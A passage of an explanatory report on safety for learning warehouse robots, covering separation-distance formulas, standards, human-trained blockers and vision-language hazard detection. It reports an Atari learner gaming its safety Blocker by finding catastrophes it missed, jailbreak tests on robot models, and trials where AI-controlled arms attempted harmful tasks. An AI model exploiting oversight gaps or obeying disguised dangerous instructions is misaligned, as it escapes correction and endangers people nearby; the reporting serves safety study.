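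All four designs begin with somebody deciding what counts as harm. They differ mainly in how much information they also need about how the robot moves. Defining harm in advance works well for collisions, because engineers can write a formula for the distance to almost any object without knowing what the object is. It works much less well for damage to parcels, because a formula for the safety of a closed box would have to include what is inside it.

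In the ten-setting example, a filter could block the two harmful settings only if someone gave it a list of them, and that list would be the hazard map the robot doesn't have.

### Stopping before a person is within reach

Industrial robots already have simpler safety layers. A safety-rated sensor, such as a laser scanner or a light curtain across the opening of a cell, checks itself for faults and stops the robot if it finds one. The safety system triggers a protective stop automatically, while a person has to trigger an emergency stop.

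Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot keep moving near people as long as the gap between them is large enough. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, set out the method in a technical specification on collaborative robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, give guidance on the equation for the minimum distance, which engineers can write as

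*S* = *v*_h · (*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r · *T*_r + *B* + *C* + *Z*

*v*_h is the person's speed towards the robot and *v*_r is the robot's speed towards the person. *T*_r is the time the system takes to react, and *T*_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. *B* is the distance the robot covers while braking. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions.

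Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, a common figure in safety design. The arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so braking takes another 0.2 seconds and 0.1 metres. Before the arm stops, the person covers 0.48 metres and the arm covers 0.2 metres, including 0.1 metres while reacting. Adding allowances of 0.2 metres for *C* and 0.1 metres for *Z* gives a minimum distance of 0.98 metres. If the arm moves at 2 metres per second, the minimum distance rises to 1.7 metres.

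The calculation doesn't depend on why the person is there, so an inspector, a lost visitor and a worker chasing a dropped parcel all get the same protection.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes speed limits for vehicles on a shared floor that depend on their distance from a person. Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, gives the example of a vehicle that can travel at 2 metres per second. It must go no faster than 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and no faster than 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre.

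These limits look reasonable compared with the formula. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and the same 0.3 metres of allowances, a vehicle needs about 1.6 metres at the higher of these two speeds and just under 1 metre at the lower one. At 2 metres per second it would need almost 3.3 metres, so it has to start slowing well before anyone is within 2 metres.

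Negri also describes ways in which such a system could fail without any part breaking. A passing robot could block the scanner's view for 67 milliseconds just as somebody steps out. A zone designed for 20 robots could hold 50, which in his scenario raises the processing delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds. If a person and a vehicle approach each other at a combined 3.6 metres per second, they get 57 centimetres closer during the extra delay.

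He proposes a supervisor that monitors for unfamiliar sensor readings, worn sensors and delays, and slows the vehicle to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds of detecting one. Two seconds is too long to protect someone who is already close, so the design also requires a stop command within a tenth of a second in 95% of cases. In March 2026, Amazon was still developing the framework and had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots.

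### Should the safety layer itself use AI?

Engineers usually keep safety functions separate from the learned policy. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues that AI may choose a robot's route and improve it with experience, but the system that stops the robot should follow fixed rules that people can check. That system should still work when the navigation software misreads its surroundings or fails. Michael Bearman, who wrote the article, is an executive at the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to SupplyChainBrain, so he knows the equipment but also has a commercial interest in how customers judge it.

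The argument depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. Suppose the learned software fails to slow down in one encounter out of 1,000, and the scanner fails to stop the robot in one out of 100,000. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail in one encounter out of 100 million. But if both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens could disable them at once, and this calculation would no longer hold.

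Fixed rules also let engineers state how reliable a safety function is, using performance levels that run from a to e. At level d, the function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 8,000 hours a year could still have up to eight such failures annually, though most would probably happen with nobody in the way.

It is hard to show anything comparable for a neural network that recognises people. Negri sets a target of detecting hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 test scenarios, which a system could meet while missing hazards in 1,000 of them. In one of his scenarios, a network fails because workers are wearing yellow vests that its training data didn't prepare it for.

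NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware for robots, takes the opposite position in its announcement of the Halos safety system, arguing that traditional safety methods can't cope once robots work outside enclosures and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Part of the system uses cameras around the site to detect people that the robot's own sensors may miss. With a camera above a blind corner, the system could warn a vehicle about somebody behind a stack of cages, whom the vehicle's own scanners couldn't detect.

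NVIDIA also separates the safety functions from the main computer, running them on an isolated part of the chip with its own power supply and clock, so the disagreement is mainly about how the safety system should perceive people. The company cites over 18,000 engineering years of safety work, but that work was on road vehicles, where the surroundings and typical accidents differ from those in a warehouse.

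The risk depends largely on what the AI is allowed to do. If it can only make the robot slow down earlier, its mistakes cause delays. But if it can cancel a stop because it has classified the object ahead as a pallet, one mistake can injure somebody. Operators will be tempted to allow this second use because unnecessary stops are expensive, and Bearman's warning seems most justified here.

### Standards for a robot that keeps learning

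The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, applies to complete robot cells and covers speed limits, fences, protective stops and minimum separation distances. ISO published the current edition on 5 February 2025. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, this edition now includes the earlier specification on collaborative robots, with its rules on separation and limiting force.

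The new edition also changes how reliable each safety function has to be. *More safety for humans and machines*, by the safety-sensor maker SICK, explains that the old edition often required performance level d for everything, while the new one sets the level for each function based on its risk.

These rules mostly concern the cell and its safety functions, so an arm could in principle update its policy every night, provided the safety functions still kept it within the speeds, forces and space that people had assessed. If the new policy worked better at 2 metres per second than at 1, someone would have to reassess the cell before the arm could speed up, because the separation distance in the earlier example would rise from 0.98 to 1.7 metres.

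ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks. Its latest published edition is from 2023, and ISO registered a draft replacement on 8 April 2026. A separate ISO working draft covers other mobile robots in industrial settings. Under the same approach, a truck that learns new routes would need stopping and speed functions that work on every route it might choose.

Humanoids need another standard, because a robot that balances can't be made safe just by cutting its power. EHS Today notes that a wheeled robot with a flat battery stays where it is, while a two-legged one weighing up to 150 pounds falls over. BSI, the British standards body, says the existing standards either exclude balancing robots or don't deal with the risks of moving around a workplace. ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap, and it was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being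 Built*, by the equipment maker Novanta, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Companies are planning to deploy humanoids before the main standard for them is published.

Another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers AI used in safety functions themselves. Negri expected it in 2026, and NVIDIA describes it as an emerging standard. Negri reads it as requiring continuous monitoring, checks while the system runs and a way to reduce the system's activity gradually when something is wrong. Such checks matter most for a robot that learns after installation, because the robot tested at delivery would soon have changed.

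The EU's Machinery Regulation deals with learning more directly, through special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system must not make the machine go beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The regulation was adopted in 2023 and, after a later correction to the date, applies from 20 January 2027.

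The maker's risk assessment must also include hazards that people can foresee, when the machine is sold, from how it is meant to evolve. Makers therefore have to consider what the robot might learn, but they can't list hazards that nobody can foresee.

If self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, the regulation requires an independent body to assess it. A maker can avoid this assessment by letting the arm's policy learn while a fixed system handles the stops, which is a practical reason to keep learning out of the safety system. It is less clear how the rules apply to an arm that never learns by itself but receives a newly trained policy from its maker every month.

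None of this protects much against dangerous contents. ISO 10218-2, ISO 3691-4 and DIN's draft for balancing robots, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, all exclude handling loads whose nature can lead to dangerous situations, such as molten metal and acids. Unlike a steelworks moving molten metal, a parcel carrier may not know that a box contains a bottle of acid, so it can't always tell whether a particular lift is within their scope.

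### How much can broad limits cover?

Engineers can argue that they don't need to name every hazard. If a robot moves slowly, presses gently and works where nobody can reach it, many unknown failures will do little harm whatever causes them.

The kinetic energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. An arm and parcel with a combined moving mass of 20 kilograms carry 40 joules at 2 metres per second but only 2.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second. Slowing the arm therefore reduces the energy of a collision whether it hits somebody because of a software error, a mislabelled image or a policy that has learned unexpected behaviour.

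The accident records also support a separate safety layer. Most of the deaths and severe injuries described earlier involved a robot striking or trapping somebody, and limits on force, speed and access address those events. At the South Korean vegetable plant, a scanner that stopped the robot whenever anything was within the robot's reach would not have needed to distinguish the man from a box.

However, such a scanner has to stay on, and people who repair or test a robot may have to switch off part of the protection. The opening where parcels enter must also let boxes through while keeping people out. These are old problems in industrial safety, and a learned policy makes them worse only because the robot's next movement may be harder to predict.

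Broad limits also slow the arm down. Carrying a box 1 metre takes 2 seconds at 0.5 metres per second, but half a second at 2 metres per second. That 1.5-second difference is large for an arm that has only four seconds for each parcel. Fences are often a better choice, because an arm that nobody can reach can be allowed to move quickly.

A robot can cause some kinds of harm with very little force. If an arm presses on a can with 60 newtons through a suction cup of 20 square centimetres, the pressure is about 30 kilopascals, less than a third of atmospheric pressure. If the same force acts through a metal corner of 1 square millimetre, the pressure is 2,000 times as high and may pierce the can. In the New Jersey accident, the pressure inside the can spread the bear repellent, so a limit on the robot's own energy would not have contained it. EHS Today blames that accident on a safety system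 that took no account of what the robot was handling, and argues that a site assessment would have caught the gap, but the assessors would still have had to identify the can as a hazard.

A robot arm can crack a bottle inside a parcel without exceeding its force limit. The leaking parcel can then travel the whole length of a conveyor without triggering anything. By the time someone smells the liquid, it may have soaked 20 other parcels, and stopping the arm won't stop the leak.

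A badly built stack is a similar hazard. An arm can set a heavy box on a weak one, gently and at low speed, with nobody nearby. The lower box sags, and the pile falls ten minutes later when a worker walks past. Every reading was within its limit when the arm let go. Engineers could add a limit on how boxes may be stacked, as CoPack did in simulation, but only because they already know that stacks can collapse.

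In the ten-setting example, an operator might ban the two strongest suction levels at both speeds, which removes four settings. Of the 45 possible harmful pairs, the ban removes both settings in 6 cases, one in 24 and neither in 15. At least one harmful setting therefore stays in use in 87% of cases, and the ban always removes at least two harmless ones. Real damage often does increase with force, so a ban like this would probably work better on real parcels, but it wouldn't stop boxes from flying off when the suction is too weak.

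## Can people or general-purpose AI models point out hazards in advance?

People and general-purpose AI models can point out many hazards that a robot has never encountered, as long as the hazard is visible. A worker knows that a wet carton may give way. A model trained on large amounts of text and pictures may recognise a leaking bottle even if no robot arm in the warehouse has ever handled one. But neither can see inside a closed box, and neither can usually tell how much force a particular parcel can take.

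### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The most direct way to use a person's judgement is to have them watch the robot learn and stop it when it is about to do serious harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) on programs learning to play Atari games. The person sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person substitutes a safe one and the program gets a penalty. The person decides case by case what counts as a catastrophe, so nobody has to write a definition.

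The software records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions. Once it performs well on records kept back for testing, it permanently replaces the person. The researchers set it to block even mildly suspicious actions, because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action.

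Human overseers watched for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

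In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000. But dying at the right moment let the player repeat part of the first level, which earned more points than going on to the second. The learner was therefore rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, it had learned after 16 million frames to run along the top of the screen to a corner and wait there for its pursuer. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

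A parcel arm could exploit a Blocker in the same way. If squeezing boxes hard saves time, an arm rewarded for speed will tend to learn whatever kind of squeezing the Blocker fails to detect.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The learners never stopped causing catastrophes, and in Pong this seems to be because the learner kept forgetting how bad they were. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between about one in a billion and three in ten, and it had to cause an occasional catastrophe to relearn. This forgetting is a good reason to keep the Blocker running after training.

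The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A warehouse that retrains its policy every week might therefore be able to keep the same Blocker, at least for simple hazards.

### How much watching it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend watching as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

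where *t* is the average time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the learner attempts, and *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N* was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The time needed grows quickly as catastrophes become rarer, so a better starting policy makes the Blocker harder to train. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such a careful learner, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

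Suppose a parcel arm makes one lift every four seconds, and a supervisor would want to block one lift in 1,000. Collecting 120 examples of lifts to block would take 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. If the supervisor would block only one in 100,000, it would take more than six years of 40-hour weeks. Few people could stay alert for that long with so little to do. Staging failures, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did for their safety critic, would shorten the work.

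Another option is for the supervisor to check only unfamiliar cases. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the software could block any action that seems to lead to an unfamiliar state and send it to a person, who would not have to judge it immediately. A parcel arm could divert unfamiliar parcels to a side lane. If these made up 1% of parcels, each arm would divert nine an hour, and one person could check them for several arms. This works only if the software recognises unfamiliar parcels, and it would not divert a box of glasses that looks like a box of towels.

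### When a supervisor can't help

In the Atari experiments, a player could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseer only had to see trouble coming and didn't need to be good at the game. Saunders and colleagues chose these catastrophes for this reason, but they point out that other mistakes happen hundreds of frames before their consequences. Similarly, a warehouse arm that sets a heavy box on a weak one makes its mistake long before the stack falls.

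The work also has to be slow enough for a person to follow. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds for an observation. In that time, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.6 metres, which is most of the reach of Amazon's arm. A supervisor could approve a lift before it starts, but could rarely intervene in time if it went wrong halfway. Slowing the arm would help, but the robot would handle fewer parcels and therefore learn more slowly.

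In the example with ten handling settings, a supervisor couldn't tell which two are harmful until a parcel tore, and by then the camera over the conveyor would have detected the damage anyway. General knowledge about packaging would help the supervisor more than watching the arm.

People can also give wrong safety signals, and Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that safe learning methods often ignore this possibility. They add that several supervisors may disagree, and they consider the human labour needed for complex real-world tasks prohibitive. They propose two-way communication, in which the robot asks questions and shows when it is unsure, for example by hesitating visibly. The paper sets out a research programme but does not test it.

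### Taking over a physical robot

On physical robots, the supervisor often takes control for a few seconds instead of only blocking an action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several ways to learn from this. In DAgger, an expert gives the right action for states the learner itself reaches. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor choose when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how new and risky the situation is.

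Another method, RLIF, gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over, so the robot can learn from the interruption even if the person's correction is clumsy. If a tall box starts to lean and a supervisor grabs the controls, the arm learns that its last few movements were bad, even though the box never fell. A takeover can therefore reveal a near miss that a camera looking for torn parcels would not. HIL-SERL goes further by storing the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as part of the robot's own experience.

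These methods generally still require a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second learning program, which also decides when to return control. The program learns at the same time as the robot's policy, and a person can still take over as a backup. This could save a lot of labour, but the program also has to learn which situations are dangerous, so the person probably matters most at the start.

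### A demonstration as a safe start

A person can also show the robot one movement that works and let it learn variations. *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (Kasaei, Voncina and Kasaei, 2026) applies this approach to a robot that throws objects into a basket beyond its reach. Throwing is faster than passing the object to the robot's other arm, but obstacles may be in the way.

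A demonstrator first guided the arm through a throw by hand. The policy then learned to adjust only four numbers: the starting and final angles of the shoulder joint, the moment the gripper opens and the duration of the movement. The rest of the throw stayed as demonstrated, so the robot never had to try random movements of the whole arm.

Training took place in simulation, with up to five obstacles in random positions. In the version that worked best, the policy's input is a 15 by 15 grid of the scene, in which cells near the basket have positive values and cells near obstacles have negative ones. The grid stays the same size however many obstacles there are, so one policy can handle different numbers of obstacles. Training took 250,000 simulated throws.

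In simulation, the policy hit the basket in 97% of throws without obstacles and 92% with five when it threw the milk carton used in training. It hit the basket in 82% of throws with five obstacles when it threw a drink can it had never thrown before. With a sneaker and three obstacles, it succeeded in 93% of simulated throws. A physical robot using the policy without further training made the same sneaker throw in 14 of 20 attempts with a basket of the original size and 18 of 20 with one about 1.5 times as wide. Kasaei and colleagues attribute the real robot's failures to errors in locating objects, delays in opening the gripper and unstable grips.

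These figures count throws that landed in the basket, so a miss that lands on an empty floor and one that hits something both count as failures. The researchers don't report a separate collision rate, although they mention that some simulated throws hit obstacles because their arc was too shallow.

The reward also differs little between a throw that hits an obstacle and a harmless miss. A throw into the basket earns 1, and a throw that moves an obstacle earns 0. With distances in metres, a throw that misses by half a metre without hitting anything earns about 0.06, provided the object ends up closer to the basket than it started. If one way of throwing succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise hits an obstacle, it averages 0.90. If another succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise misses harmlessly by half a metre, it averages about 0.81. The policy would therefore learn the first, which causes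 more collisions.

The demonstration narrowed the search, but the simulator prevented physical harm during learning. A demonstrated throw also doesn't show that its variations are safe, since a faster throw pulls harder on the grip. The reward doesn't measure how hard the object lands, which matters more for a parcel than for a sneaker.

A parcel arm could use a demonstration as the safe starting point that a method such as SafeMDP needs, but one demonstration is weak evidence of safety. In the ten-setting example, a setting chosen at random has a 20% chance of being harmful. If a person demonstrates it once without damaging the parcel, the chance falls only to about 18%. After 30 lifts without damage, it is about 1%. At first, most of the confidence would have to come from the demonstrator's experience. Reinforcement learning can also bring back dangerous behaviour after a robot has learned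 a safe policy from demonstrations (Saunders et al.).

### Models that recognise hazards in images

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model also produces movement commands for a robot. These models learn from far more than one robot's experience, so they may recognise a frayed cable or a bottle on its side even if the robot has never had an accident with one.

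Google DeepMind connects the two kinds of model in its Gemini Robotics system. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. One part of the system analyses instructions and camera video and plans what to do, and another turns the plan into movements (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*). The planning part can therefore reject a task before the arm moves.

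Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Google trained its new model to notice people, babies and pets, as well as fire and chemical risks. Google claims the model can refuse dangerous instructions, steer the robot around a hazard and ask a person for help. For a parcel arm, asking for help could mean leaving a dripping box on the belt and calling somebody.

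General-purpose models may also help earlier, when developers build a simulator. UA.News reports that Google used another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, to create thousands of simulations from real camera data, which helped the robots cope with new tasks and conditions. A similar model might add soft boxes and leaking bottles to a simulated parcel pile, but the simulator would still need realistic figures for when a box gives way.

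### What Google's safety tests measured

Google's most relevant results are for robots working near obstacles and people. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that the share of tasks completed safely rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. It gives no starting rates and doesn't make clear whether the tests used physical robots. If the rate near people had been 60%, a relative rise of 43% would bring it to about 86%, and about one task in seven would still not be completed safely. Some of those failures might be harmless, such as a robot stopping before it finishes.

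A second test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, uses 1,500 prompts to check whether disguised requests can trick a robot's model into a dangerous action. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8% with Argon, compared with 73.5% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, while kv.by reports 99.5% and 82%. Both accounts show a large improvement in refusing dangerous requests, but a warehouse robot is usually given an innocent request to move the next parcel, and the danger comes from the parcel itself.

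A benchmark for the previous version was closer to this problem. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests passed between it and the movement model, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026).

Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids, using Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. The job was repetitive, so this result is weak evidence of how the robots would treat an unfamiliar hazard.

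Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* includes an example in which a model identifies electric shock as the danger in a video and works out the last moment when someone could intervene. The same page describes models that stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but cautions that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a warehouse would still need its ordinary protective stops.

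Delay is another reason to keep them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so commands take time to arrive. If an answer took half a second, an arm moving at 2 metres per second would travel a metre before receiving it. The model could more usefully inspect the next parcel while the arm is placing the current one.

### Independent tests and poor images

Robocurve, an American robot-testing company, asked three AI models to carry out five plainly dangerous tasks with a pair of real robot arms. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that the models rarely refused in the 300 trials. Almost all the refusals came from one model on one task, where the instruction named a violent act and the target looked human. When the danger came from the objects or substances, the two general-purpose models almost always attempted the task.

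This is discouraging for parcel sorting, where the danger nearly always comes from the object. However, the trials don't show that the models failed to detect the danger, because they may have detected it and followed the instructions anyway. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that the test used only five scenes and one wording for each instruction, and that the third model cannot refuse in words.

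In a later Robocurve experiment, five models attempted harmful instructions in about a quarter of trials with clear images and nearly nine in ten with blurred ones, according to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026). The researchers blurred the images deliberately, but dust, condensation or fast movement could also spoil a warehouse camera's picture. A model that inspects parcels should therefore stop and request help when an image is poor.

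Good answers in text are also poor evidence of safe behaviour in a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, presented both as written scenarios and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe answers in writing. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the results don't show how often such errors would happen in ordinary use. They suggest that a model's ability to name a hazard in a written test shouldn't be given much weight until somebody has tested the model with a camera and a moving arm.

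### What a model could tell the parcel arm

A model that inspects images could help detect leaks, which a safety layer's limits on speed, force and distance do not catch. It might detect a wet patch before the arm lifts the box, or read the sender's flammable-goods label. It could also detect a worn suction cup.

A model that looks for rare hazards will raise many false alarms. Suppose one parcel in 10,000 leaks visibly, and the model catches 90% of leaks but also flags 1% of sound parcels. In a 40-hour week of 36,000 lifts, it would catch about three leaks and raise about 360 false alarms. If each flagged parcel took 30 seconds to check, a person would spend about three hours a week checking them. That seems manageable for leaks, but checking for a dozen such hazards would be nearly a full-time job.

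A model may also predict a danger correctly without identifying where it begins. It may predict that strong suction tears thin plastic, but a safe limit for the arm depends on whether tearing starts at the third suction level or the fourth. That varies with the particular film, the suction cups and the speed. Somebody has to measure it, or the arm has to learn it by damaging parcels.

Even an imprecise warning can reduce that damage. In the ten-setting example, suppose a model examines the parcel and flags four settings as risky, and each of the two harmful settings has an 80% chance of being flagged. If the arm avoids all four, at least one harmful setting stays in use in 36% of cases, compared with 87% if the operator bans four at random. The arm can then learn by elimination among the other six. It damages one parcel for each harmful setting the model missed, an average of 0.4 parcels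 instead of two.

The drawback is that the arm gives up at least two harmless settings, one of which might have been the fastest. It could try the flagged settings later on test parcels with cheap contents. The 80% in this example is also an assumption. An operator would have to compare the model's warnings with actual damage to find the real figure for its own parcels.
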